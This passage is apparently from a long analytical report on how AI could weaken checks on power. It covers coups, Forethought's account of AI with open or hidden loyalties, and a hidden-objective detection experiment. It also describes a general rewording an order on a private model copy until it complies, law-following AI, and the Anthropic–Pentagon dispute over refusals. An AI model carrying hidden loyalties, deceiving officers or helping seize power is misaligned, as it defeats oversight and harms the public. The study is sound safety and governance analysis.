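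AI could also make joint resistance fail, whereas the calculation so far assumes that it always works. Let *s* be the chance that resistance succeeds, and suppose that after a failed attempt the abuse continues and nobody tries again. An unpaid group then gains 36*p* only with probability *s*, so its threshold rises to 1/(36*s*). For a paid group, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 1/5 + 2/(45*s*).

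| Chance that joint resistance works | Risk at which an unpaid group resists | Risk at which a paid group resists |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8% | 24.4% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
| 10% | 27.8% | 64.4% |
| 5% | 55.6% | never |

If resistance had a 5% chance of success, a paid group would stand aside even if it were certain to be the victim next time and every time after that. The table makes resistance look more attractive than it is, because it leaves out the punishment that rulers usually impose after failed revolts.

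Precise targeting and automated enforcement therefore weaken constitutional limits in different ways. Better information among bystanders can partly offset precise targeting, since *p* depends on what people believe about the ruler, but it does little against automated enforcement. If drones and automated police can clear any square, it is rational for people to stay at home even when the constitution defines the limit clearly and everyone agrees that the ruler has violated it.

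Today, resistance often works because officials won't carry out the ruler's orders, but officials must coordinate too. A tax inspector who refuses alone loses her job, but she can help stop a policy if her whole department refuses with her. Dragu and Polborn argue that widely known human rights laws help administrators coordinate by letting them predict which orders their colleagues will refuse. In *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* (2018), Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech add that officials have less reason to comply with an unlawful order if they expect the next law-abiding government not to enforce it. Both accounts assume that the officials are humans who worry about their future.

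### Why did the rich ever share power?

Weingast's game begins with groups that can already stop a ruler if they act together. It doesn't explain why people with a monopoly of power would give some of it up, as happened in nineteenth-century Britain. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927, and the rich could presumably have foreseen a rise like this.

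*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich extended the vote because they feared a revolution and could not credibly promise to share their wealth. The poor can threaten revolt only at certain moments, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war. The rich can buy them off then, but everyone knows the payments will stop when the danger has passed. The vote lets the poor set taxes in later years, which makes the promise to share wealth credible.

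An example with numbers, again invented but consistent with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, illustrates the argument. Nine-tenths of the people are poor and earn 50 each, while the rest earn 550, so average income is 100. The highest workable tax is 40%. If the government shares the proceeds equally, everyone receives 40, and a poor person, who keeps 30 after tax, ends up with 70. A revolution would destroy 46% of the economy and divide the rest among the poor, who would get 60 each. The poor therefore prefer the vote to a revolution, and a revolution to the status quo.

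With a discount factor of 0.9, a steady income is worth ten times its amount in one period. A revolution is thus worth 600 to a poor person, and the vote is worth 700. If the rich keep power but pay the full transfer while they are threatened, the poor person gets 500 from her own earnings and 20 extra today. Later, she gets the extra 20 only in periods when revolt is possible again. If the chance of this is *q* in each period, the later transfers are worth 9 × 20 × *q* = 180*q*. The promise is enough to prevent a revolution only if:

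520 + 180*q* > 600, or *q* > 4/9 (44%)

The rich have to concede the vote if threats from the poor are rare enough. If threats are more frequent, the rich can keep power and pay the poor instead, because the poor can expect to pose a threat again soon. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, set up a welfare state.

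If revolt is never a threat, *q* is zero and the rich concede neither votes nor transfers, so the poor have only their 50. Even this is too optimistic for people whose work AI has replaced, because in the model the 50 comes from what they own and can do, and automation could eliminate most of it.

In the model in Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the rich can repress a revolt as well as buy it off, and they can overthrow a democracy later. They weigh the cost of repression against the taxes they would pay under democracy. Surveillance and automated policing would make repression cheaper, and an economy in which nearly all income goes to capital would give voters more to tax. Both changes would give the rich more reason to repress.

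Rulers also bind themselves to people they need. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers a leader who needs supporters to fight for him but can reward them only after he wins. Since they have reason to doubt that he will, he can reassure them by letting them assemble as a court that could bring him down if he cheats any of them. This helps to explain why even harsh rulers accept some limits, but the court protects the leader's supporters rather than the general population. A leader with automated forces might need fewer supporters, and so would have less reason to create such a court.

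These models could exaggerate the role of fear. Acemoglu and Robinson consider the threat of revolution the main reason poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, but they accept that changing values, rivalry among elite factions and pressure from the middle class probably contributed too, especially to votes for women. If values mattered more than they think, a population that poses no threat has somewhat less to worry about. Their 2000 model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back, so it is less useful for predicting whether people will keep the vote than for explaining how they got it.

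### Keeping the vote and losing the argument

Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 paper, *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, explains how owners who dislike what voters choose can use actual power to get their way without abolishing elections. When a reform takes formal power from an elite, its members have more reason to spend on lobbying, bribes, control of the press or armed men. This spending can offset part of the reform or, under some conditions, all of it. Acemoglu and Robinson call the result captured democracy, in which elections continue but economic policy still favours the elite.

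Small groups have an advantage in this contest. In a country of 100 adults where 90 live on transfers and 10 own everything, a tax increase that gives each recipient $2,000 costs the owners $180,000, or $18,000 each, so each owner has nine times as much at stake as each recipient. Ten people can also easily agree on a plan and will notice if one of them doesn't contribute.

The American South after the Civil War is one of Acemoglu and Robinson's examples. Black men gained the vote, and from 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred the states from denying it to them because of their race. White landowners nonetheless used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to keep an economy based on cheap Black labour. The amendment stayed the same over the following century, but most Black southerners could vote again only after Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965 and federal officials arrived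 to enforce it. The landowners needed the people they repressed, so the case also suggests that being needed does not by itself protect people's rights.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, modelled a long contest in which elites and the rest of society both build up their capacity to get their way. If elites get far ahead, the state becomes despotic. If society dominates, the state stays weak. An inclusive state requires the two sides to remain fairly close. A technology that suddenly gives one side a lead could therefore do lasting damage, even if the other side might eventually have caught up.

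One possible remedy is to give owners less to fear from losing an election. A post on Econlib quotes Weingast's observation that "all successful constitutions lower the stakes of politics". If the constitution capped the tax on AI profits at, say, 40%, owners who lost an election would know the most they could be taxed and might not think it worth subverting the next one. Non-owners would be giving up revenue for security, and it is not obvious that the trade would be worthwhile. A cap that is too low could leave them poor and still dependent, and owners might accept the cap but continue lobbying.

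### Which rights change what governments do?

If elites can offset formal power, we might expect constitutional rights to do very little. The law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested this in *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020). They compared the rights in each of the world's constitutions with how governments behave, and added case studies and survey experiments.

For many rights, they found little sign that a constitutional guarantee improves government behaviour. Constitutional bans on torture and protections for free speech did not reliably lead governments to treat people better, and constitutional rights to education and healthcare were not clearly associated with higher spending on them. The results were better for rights that people exercise through organisations, namely freedom of religion and the rights to form unions and political parties.

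Their explanation fits Weingast's game well. When the police beat a man in a cell, he is usually alone, and other people may never hear of it. A ban on a church or union threatens the organization's existence, which gives it a motive to resist. It also already has members, money, premises and often a lawyer, so it has the means to coordinate its members. No member of a banned union is in the position of the bystander in the worked example.

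This evidence is mostly correlational. Governments that already intend to tolerate unions may be more willing to guarantee them in a constitution, and statistical controls can't fully rule out that explanation. Organisations can also strike bargains that serve themselves, as when a favoured church keeps its privileges in return for staying silent while the government harasses smaller churches. Still, the difference between the two kinds of right is useful to anyone drafting a constitution, especially because there is a plausible mechanism behind it.

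Much of the law that applies to AI relies on individual rights. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) criticise rules borrowed from data protection for this reliance. Such rules give each person a claim over harm to herself, such as a right to an explanation or redress, but leave little room to challenge a concentration of power that affects everyone slightly. If an automated system reduced someone's benefits, she could perhaps find out why, but she could not contest one company's control over the system that decides everyone's benefits.

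AI also threatens some organisations more than others. A union gets its money from members' wages and its influence from their ability to strike, so a payroll workers' union would lose both if software did the payroll. Parties, churches and tenants' associations depend less on their members having jobs. A right to unionise may therefore protect people best before they lose their work, after which they would need another organisation to protect them.

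### Testing a clause

All this suggests three questions about any constitutional clause meant to protect non-owners: who can invoke it, who enforces it, and what burden enforcement places on them. A clause stating that every citizen has a right to a fair share of the wealth AI creates does badly on all three. Nobody can tell when a government has broken it, a court could easily decide that the matter is for politicians, and a judge who disagreed would have to devise a budget.

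The amendment in the opening example does better, because an equal share is easy to check. But if only individuals can sue, a clerk who is missing a $900 payment is unlikely to spend $20,000 on a lawyer. An association with 200,000 members who each pay $10 has $2 million a year to spend and would still exist for the next case. The drafters could give such associations an explicit right to sue on their members' behalf.

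Constitutional limits could also let people act before their payments stop. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue that people subject to automated decisions have no real way to refuse them and that their rights apply only after the harm. They would let local bodies such as tenants' councils authorise or reject algorithmic tools in their own domains. In matters of conscience, they would protect individuals against a credible threat of interference, without requiring proof of harm. The same principle could let an association challenge a proposed change to the payment software before it causes anyone to miss a rent payment.

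Enforcement is harder to arrange, because a court can order the treasury to pay, but somebody at the treasury has to send the money. Making payment the default helps, since the president then needs other people's cooperation to stop it. It also helps if judges, soldiers and treasury staff receive the same payment under the same formula, because they could then lose out from a precedent that lets the president choose who gets paid. Madison hoped that a country's size would make such abuse harder to organise, which is another reason to spread enforcement across many places.

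Of the three factors, the effort and risk of enforcement are the easiest to overlook. King John's barons could enforce their charter only by fighting a war, so they had no practical remedy for lesser breaches. Easier remedies let people respond to small violations. For example, a complaint can suspend a cut until a court has heard the case, or a rule can protect the job of an official who refuses to make the cut. Mass protest is available when these remedies fail, but it takes more effort, carries more risk and often doesn't succeed.

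A constitutional clause that seems enforceable as written can fail later if the people it relies on lose their positions. In the example, a treasury clerk might refuse to delete two cities from the payment list, and her colleagues might back her. If software handles the list and only the president's office controls it, the president can have the cities deleted without the staff's cooperation.

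## What happens to checks on government when AI does the work of officials and soldiers?

A president who wants to stop payments to two cities still needs lawyers, managers and programmers to carry out the order, and any of them could refuse, stall or leak it. A large staff will probably include someone willing to take that risk. If 100 people handle an order, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A hundred copies of one AI model would mostly react alike, so the chance could be nearer 5%. Real people don't decide independently, since they look at what their colleagues do before risking their jobs, and copies of a model may react differently if they see different documents. The effect of one refusal or leak also depends on who is responsible, since a single programmer's leak can start a court case, while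 one reluctant soldier in a battalion changes very little.

### Why do coups fail?

Coups are a good source of evidence on when armed people obey. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh examined 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh argues that officers in a coup face a problem like that of the tenants deciding whether to withhold their rent. Each officer wants to end up on the winning side, so he backs whichever side he expects the others to back. On this account, the outcome depends on those expectations more than on which side is stronger or more popular.

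Plotters therefore try to make victory look settled. They seize the broadcaster and announce that the army is already with them, and if enough officers believe this, the army does join them. Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their own politics had little to do with their choice. They were also unwilling to waste their soldiers' lives on a lost cause, which is Singh's explanation for why coups are rarely bloody, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

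The success of senior officers fits this account. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) covers 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for other officers. If firepower decided coups, one might expect majors and colonels to do better, because they command the units that do the fighting. Singh thinks generals win because they have the contacts and standing to convince others that the outcome is settled. But higher rank may also bring command of more force, as Sutton (2016) points out in a review also titled *Seizing Power*.

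The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though the top military command supported it. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the parliament building in Moscow, and his side spread word that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off the assault on the building at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit, which was supposed to storm the building, later said they had refused.

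Orbach doubts that beliefs matter as little as Singh suggests. In February 1936, junior officers occupied central Tokyo while the senior generals were divided, until the emperor demanded that the army put the revolt down. After that, nobody of importance could support the rebels. In Turkey in 2016, plotters captured a television station and announced their takeover, but the president reached the public through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh said in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the coup failed because a newscaster read out an anonymous statement, so nobody knew who was behind it. The crowds probably mattered too, though a crowd can stop a tank only if the crew is unwilling to drive over people.

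The human check thus depends less on principle than it seems to. An officer who thinks a coup has already won may join it even if it is unconstitutional, so an AI system that refused unlawful orders no matter who seemed to be winning would be a better check. But AI could also remove the doubt that stopped the plotters in Moscow. A general can't ask his colonels whether they would storm parliament without revealing his plans. He could, however, test the order on a private copy of a military AI system a thousand times, reword it until the system complied, and then delete the records.

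### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in 2025. The report identifies three risk factors for a coup: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

AI systems could become openly loyal to a leader without anyone planning a coup. In one hypothetical scenario, an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The head of state can plausibly argue that the robots should obey him, since he is the commander-in-chief and armies are supposed to obey.

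A system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Davidson and his co-authors think executives at a leading AI company are best placed to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the company's research and few employees could notice. The army's own tests might come too late if the systems that designed its weapons were already compromised. Some detection is possible today. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only put questions to the model and had no access to its internals or training data, did not. This was one experiment with a fairly simple objective, but it suggests that inspectors need to do more than question a model.

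Exclusive access to advanced AI would help plotters even if soldiers remained human, because it could give a few officials or executives better hacking tools, legal analysis and political strategy than everyone who might oppose them. In another scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the army supports the coup. This would serve the same purpose as Singh's captured radio station, and would probably work better, because each officer could ask questions and get a plausible answer.

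Davidson and his co-authors call the risk "alarmingly high", but they say all three risk factors require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty matter most if governments or armies deploy that AI widely. They also acknowledge broad disagreement about whether and when AI will surpass human experts, and significant uncertainty about which rules would best prevent a coup.

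There are other reasons to doubt that a sudden coup would succeed. Armies have good reason to be careful with weapons that an enemy might hack, and the report itself expects them to test such weapons thoroughly. Methods for finding hidden loyalties may improve as quickly as methods for creating them. If several companies have comparable systems, each can examine the others' products, and a president with an excellent AI strategist will face opponents who have one too. The report answers that a war scare or a large technical lead could overwhelm these defences. That seems right, but it means a sudden coup depends on several things going wrong together. A president could take power more slowly, under less unusual conditions, by replacing reluctant officials with compliant software one department at a time. This would not require robots, and there might never be a single event that people would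 call a coup.

### What could replace human refusal?

The most direct substitute is AI that refuses illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require this, above all in government. It contrasts such systems with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their employer, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. Earlier proposals had programmers translate particular statutes into code. Current models can read the statutes, so it is more realistic to ask them to follow a broad body of law.

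The case for designing AI to follow the law is stronger for government than for business because it is hard to punish a government after it breaks the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point to immunity from lawsuits, the state's habit of paying damages on its officials' behalf, and the prospect of a pardon. Human officials still worry about prison, disgrace and hostile questions from Congress, but these risks don't deter AI unless someone designs it to behave as if they did.

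The developer would build in the refusal, but the agency would run the system, so a determined president could order a version without the refusal or retrain the model. He could also have his lawyers write an opinion that an order is legal and instruct the system to treat that opinion as final. *Law-Following AI* suggests requiring agencies to show that a system follows the law before deploying it. It also raises the possibility of nullification rules, under which, for example, a decision by a non-compliant system would have no legal effect. If courts and banks respected such a rule, the president would gain less by replacing the software, though he could still try to get his party to change the law.

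Another safeguard is to require several people's approval for grave orders. Forethought suggests either putting small groups of autonomous weapons under separate junior officers, so that a general still needs the officers' cooperation, or requiring several senior officials to approve any order to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto it. The president can remove this check by replacing the officials with friends. The figures on coups suggest that asking only generals is also risky, since the plotters who usually succeed are high-ranking political insiders. It would be safer if the legislature or the courts chose some of the approvers and the president couldn't dismiss them.

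Buying from several independent suppliers is meant to prevent one company's hidden loyalty or software flaw from compromising the whole army. Procurement officials operate this check, and a president can bypass it by declaring an emergency and giving one firm the contract. Having several suppliers also makes an unlawful order harder to carry out if each handles a separate part of the job, but easier if any one of them can do the whole job. Suppose each supplier's system independently has a 50% chance of refusing a given order. With a single supplier, the chance that the order is blocked is 50%. With three, it rises to 87.5% (1 − 0.5³) if the order needs all three systems, and falls to 12.5% (0.5³) if any one system can carry it out alone, because all three would have to refuse.

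Retained logs would let courts and legislatures see what officials asked AI to do. They might matter most for abuses in which each request looks innocent, such as legal research that gradually turns into a plan to ignore an election. The agency or the AI company would keep the logs, so a president could classify them, have them deleted or stop the logging. Automatically copying them to a server that a court controls would make deletion harder. Forethought also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each model in several places, so that outsiders can tell whether anyone has altered it since training. Logs and fingerprints don't stop an order, so they help only if someone who reads them can act in time.

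Whoever oversees a government that uses AI will need comparable tools. A parliamentary committee with a dozen staff could not read the records of a ministry that makes two million automated decisions a week, but it might manage with AI as good as the ministry's. Forethought wants the most capable systems to be available to legislators from all major parties, to auditors and, where that is safe, to the public. The oversight bodies would operate the tools themselves, but the executive could still cut their budgets, deny them security clearances or give them older models. A legislature that controls its own spending is better protected from this than an inspector inside a ministry. However, each additional body with access to strong hacking tools is another place from which someone could steal them.

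### An order that looks lawful

All of these substitutes work best when an order is plainly illegal, but a clever president will avoid giving such orders. Suppose that a statute lets him suspend payments in any area where fraud makes accurate payment impossible. He signs an order finding such fraud in the two cities that voted against him. The order would pass a check of who signed it and whether the law it cites exists. But the payment system's records show fraud in 2% of payments in both cities, the same as everywhere else, and the system estimates from past cases that there is an 85% chance a court would strike down the order.

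The 2025 workshop discussed having AI judge legality by predicting how courts would rule. A rule to refuse any order with more than a 50% chance of losing in court would protect the two cities. But it would also stop governments from testing unsettled law, which they often do legitimately, and the AI would decide the case before anyone had heard the president's lawyers. For similar reasons, *Law-Following AI* would let a system sometimes take an action it has assessed as possibly illegal. The prediction also depends on who the judges are. If the president fills the courts with loyalists, the estimate will fall from 85% to something much lower, and the system will carry out the order.

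Comparing the costs of acting and waiting would set a threshold for delay so low that it would hold up a great deal of ordinary government. Suppose 400,000 people in the two cities receive $900 a month, or $360 million in total. Waiting a month for a ruling would pay out about $7.2 million in fraudulent claims, while obeying at once would withhold about $352.8 million from people with honest claims. If a dollar wrongly withheld is as bad as a dollar wrongly paid, waiting is better whenever the chance that the order is unlawful exceeds 7.2 ÷ 352.8, or about 2%. This test again favors the cities, but no elected official would accept software that delayed every decision with a one-in-fifty chance of being illegal, and it is hard to see why one should.

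The legislature could instead decide in advance which orders have to wait. A law could, for example, delay any order stopping the income of more than 1,000 people until a judge has reviewed it, and give the judge ten days. The payment system would then only have to count recipients and send a notice, not predict how a court would rule. Orders to detain large numbers of people could work the same way. The president might respond by issuing 400 orders that each cover 1,000 people, so the law would have to treat related orders as one. He might also ignore the judge, but people can more easily agree that he has crossed a line when he openly defies a court than when they have to argue about fraud statistics.

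### Do models follow rules against power grabs?

*AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025, noted that existing rules for AI behaviour were not designed with coups in mind. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave, which forbids them to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. The absolute ban applies to flagrant cases. In other cases, Claude is supposed to weigh whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts and elections can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly. The reasoning resembles the argument about large staffs, in that power grabs have always needed many people to cooperate and Claude should be able to refuse as those people could. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company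 acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, prohibits using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance, or eroding participation in civic processes. Those prohibitions would cover much of what an aspiring autocrat might want. But both companies write their own rules and can change them.

The test results that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss mostly measure legal knowledge, not whether models would obey such rules under pressure. In 2022, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams, and by 2025 OpenAI's o3 was earning several A+ grades. But a model that recognises an illegal order may still follow it. A more useful test would give a model a job in a simulated treasury, vary only the legality of its instructions, and count how often it refuses.

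Such a test would also need to count mistaken refusals, because they are likely to outnumber the correct ones. Suppose a department issues 10,000 orders a year, of which 10 are illegal, and its AI system refuses 95% of illegal orders and 3% of legal ones. The system will correctly refuse 9 or 10 orders and wrongly refuse about 300, so roughly 97% of its refusals will be mistakes. Officials would soon learn to override it, and a president who wanted to get rid of it could cite those mistakes as a reason. Reducing mistaken refusals may therefore do as much to keep the check in place as catching the last few illegal orders.

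### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had similar complaints about Claude. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion column, the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work, but still barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that surveillance on that scale could threaten Americans' privacy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses".

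In February 2026, President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results under different statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government under a law about adversaries who might sabotage or subvert government systems. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its own model.

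On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under a broader law, which covers anyone capable of denying, disrupting or manipulating the operation of a system. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not question Anthropic's intentions, but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary. They also rejected the claim that the department was punishing Anthropic for its speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" and that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its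 restrictions honestly and openly.

Both rulings stand for now. The department can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it on department work, but the appeals ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic says it is considering its options, including further review.

Anthropic acted as a partial check on the department. The department did not get the terms it wanted from the company, and the public learned what the two sides disagreed about, which would have been less likely if a ministry had built the software itself. But the department could remove Anthropic's product and look for another, as in the unfavourable version of the three-supplier example, where the government needs only one company to agree. If every leading company had insisted on the same two restrictions, the department would have had a much harder choice.

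The appeals ruling could also let departments exclude law-following AI. If built-in limits can make a product a supply chain risk whatever the supplier's motives, a department might reject a model for refusing orders that the department's own lawyers have approved. A court might well distinguish refusing illegal orders from enforcing a company's private policy, but the ruling does not settle the question. Congress could settle it by requiring any model sold to the government to refuse illegal orders.

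Many people who dislike mass surveillance will still object to letting a company prevent it, because voters elected the president and Congress but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If a company can decide which lawful operations an army may carry out, its executives belong to the dominant group that these checks are supposed to restrain. They may also misuse the power to refuse, for example by withholding support for the defence of an ally or by dropping their objections in return for a tax break.

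The strength of this argument depends on when the company refuses and whether the government can go elsewhere. A firm that states its limits before signing is declining a sale, as any contractor may, and the government can still buy from a competitor, build its own system or ask Congress for help. If the firm is the sole supplier, or changes the software once soldiers depend on it, its refusal amounts to a veto that voters never gave it. The department said it feared such a change, though Judge Lin saw no basis for expecting sabotage. In either case, a contract is a weak way to limit domestic surveillance, because the next supplier can sign a different one. A statute would apply to every supplier, and only an elected legislature could repeal it.

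## What limits the companies that own the most capable AI?

Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, can train the most capable AI models. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count three or perhaps three and a half: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and maybe xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Their executives decide who may use these models and on what terms, and people who don't own the companies can't vote those executives out.

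Most of the chips also belong to a few companies, though partly different ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta alone has about a tenth, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google together probably own somewhat less than the two-thirds that Stead and Hobbs attribute to them. Chinese companies own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

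OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) tentatively estimates that they used 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic's share could grow quickly. If they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, they will have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public list $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases. The companies that lease to Anthropic could put pressure on it, but they are unlikely to do so on behalf of non-owners.

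The developer of an open-weight model publishes its core parameters, so anyone can download and run it. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of around three months in October 2025, and of six to seven months in cyber capabilities a year later. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

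### Could one company win for good?

A *natural monopoly* is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Training a frontier model is expensive, but answering one more question with it is cheap, so a company with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. More users may also supply more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) warns that this could let private power accumulate as well as distort the market.

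Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training matters only in relation to the size of the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it and over $10 billion in revenue. If revenue is exactly $10 billion, one company could serve everyone for $6 billion, while two that each trained a model would spend $7 billion between them. One company is therefore cheaper, as in a natural monopoly, but there is room for more. If *n* equal companies split the market, each makes a profit, in billions of dollars, of:

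10/*n* − 5/*n* − 1 = 5/*n* − 1

If training costs $1 billion, up to five companies can break even. Only one could if training cost $3 billion, and two could if it cost $1 billion but a price war cut total revenue to $7 billion. The number of companies that can break even therefore depends on whether revenue keeps up with training costs. Spending has grown enormously since those figures. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, while Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months.

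Goldstein and Salib also think any lead is short-lived. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, and by late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a better model for just over $5 million, not counting the research that made this possible. Developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so a huge stock of user data is less of an advantage. Google had the money, the computers and the key invention in 2017, but still lost its lead to newcomers.

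The record so far supports them, but rivals might not always be able to catch up. A leader could keep its best models for its own use, so nobody else could learn from their answers. AI could also speed up AI research. Suppose a follower is always four months behind. If capability doubles every four months, the leader's models are twice as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, they are sixteen times as capable. 80,000 Hours thinks the first company to automate its research might gain a lasting advantage this way, though the acceleration could also fade. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that such self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan.

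The clerk would not be safe even if competition keeps AI companies' profits low. In a scenario Goldstein and Salib consider plausible, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year from a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045. Fierce competition holds their profits to 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each, and most of the gains go to others. They add that chip or cloud companies, rather than ordinary people, could capture those gains, and they describe the four companies as immensely powerful despite their thin margins. Competition would protect the clerk as a customer, but it would also make the software that replaces her cheaper. A company that spent 1% of its $100 billion profit on politics would spend $1 billion a year.

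### Who can overrule the executives?

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It was a non-profit board with a duty to the organisation's mission rather than to investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The board had the formal power to dismiss him, but not enough actual power to sustain that decision against the employees and Microsoft. The episode also suggests that staff can restrain a frontier developer, at least while it needs them, though many of these employees had a financial stake in the company's success.

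OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The foundation held about a quarter of the shares at the time, so its control comes from special rights rather than majority ownership.

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's seven founders will jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and public investors' shares will carry the other 49.9%. Each founder still involved has one vote on how to use that share. If a simple majority of the founders decides, four people could outvote all other shareholders in a company expected to be worth $1.5 trillion.

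The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss the chief executive, only replace directors who could. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust therefore restrains the founders most when they disagree with their employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

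Founder control can protect the public from investors, because executives who can't be outvoted are freer to delay a dangerous model. Anthropic warns investors that it may give up profitable opportunities. But founder control also means that no outsider can remove the founders if their judgement or motives change. Founders still face commercial pressure, too. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic says that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own improvement, and that it won't slow frontier AI development alone.

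Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Affected people who own no shares would therefore depend on a shareholder, such as a pension fund, to bring a case.

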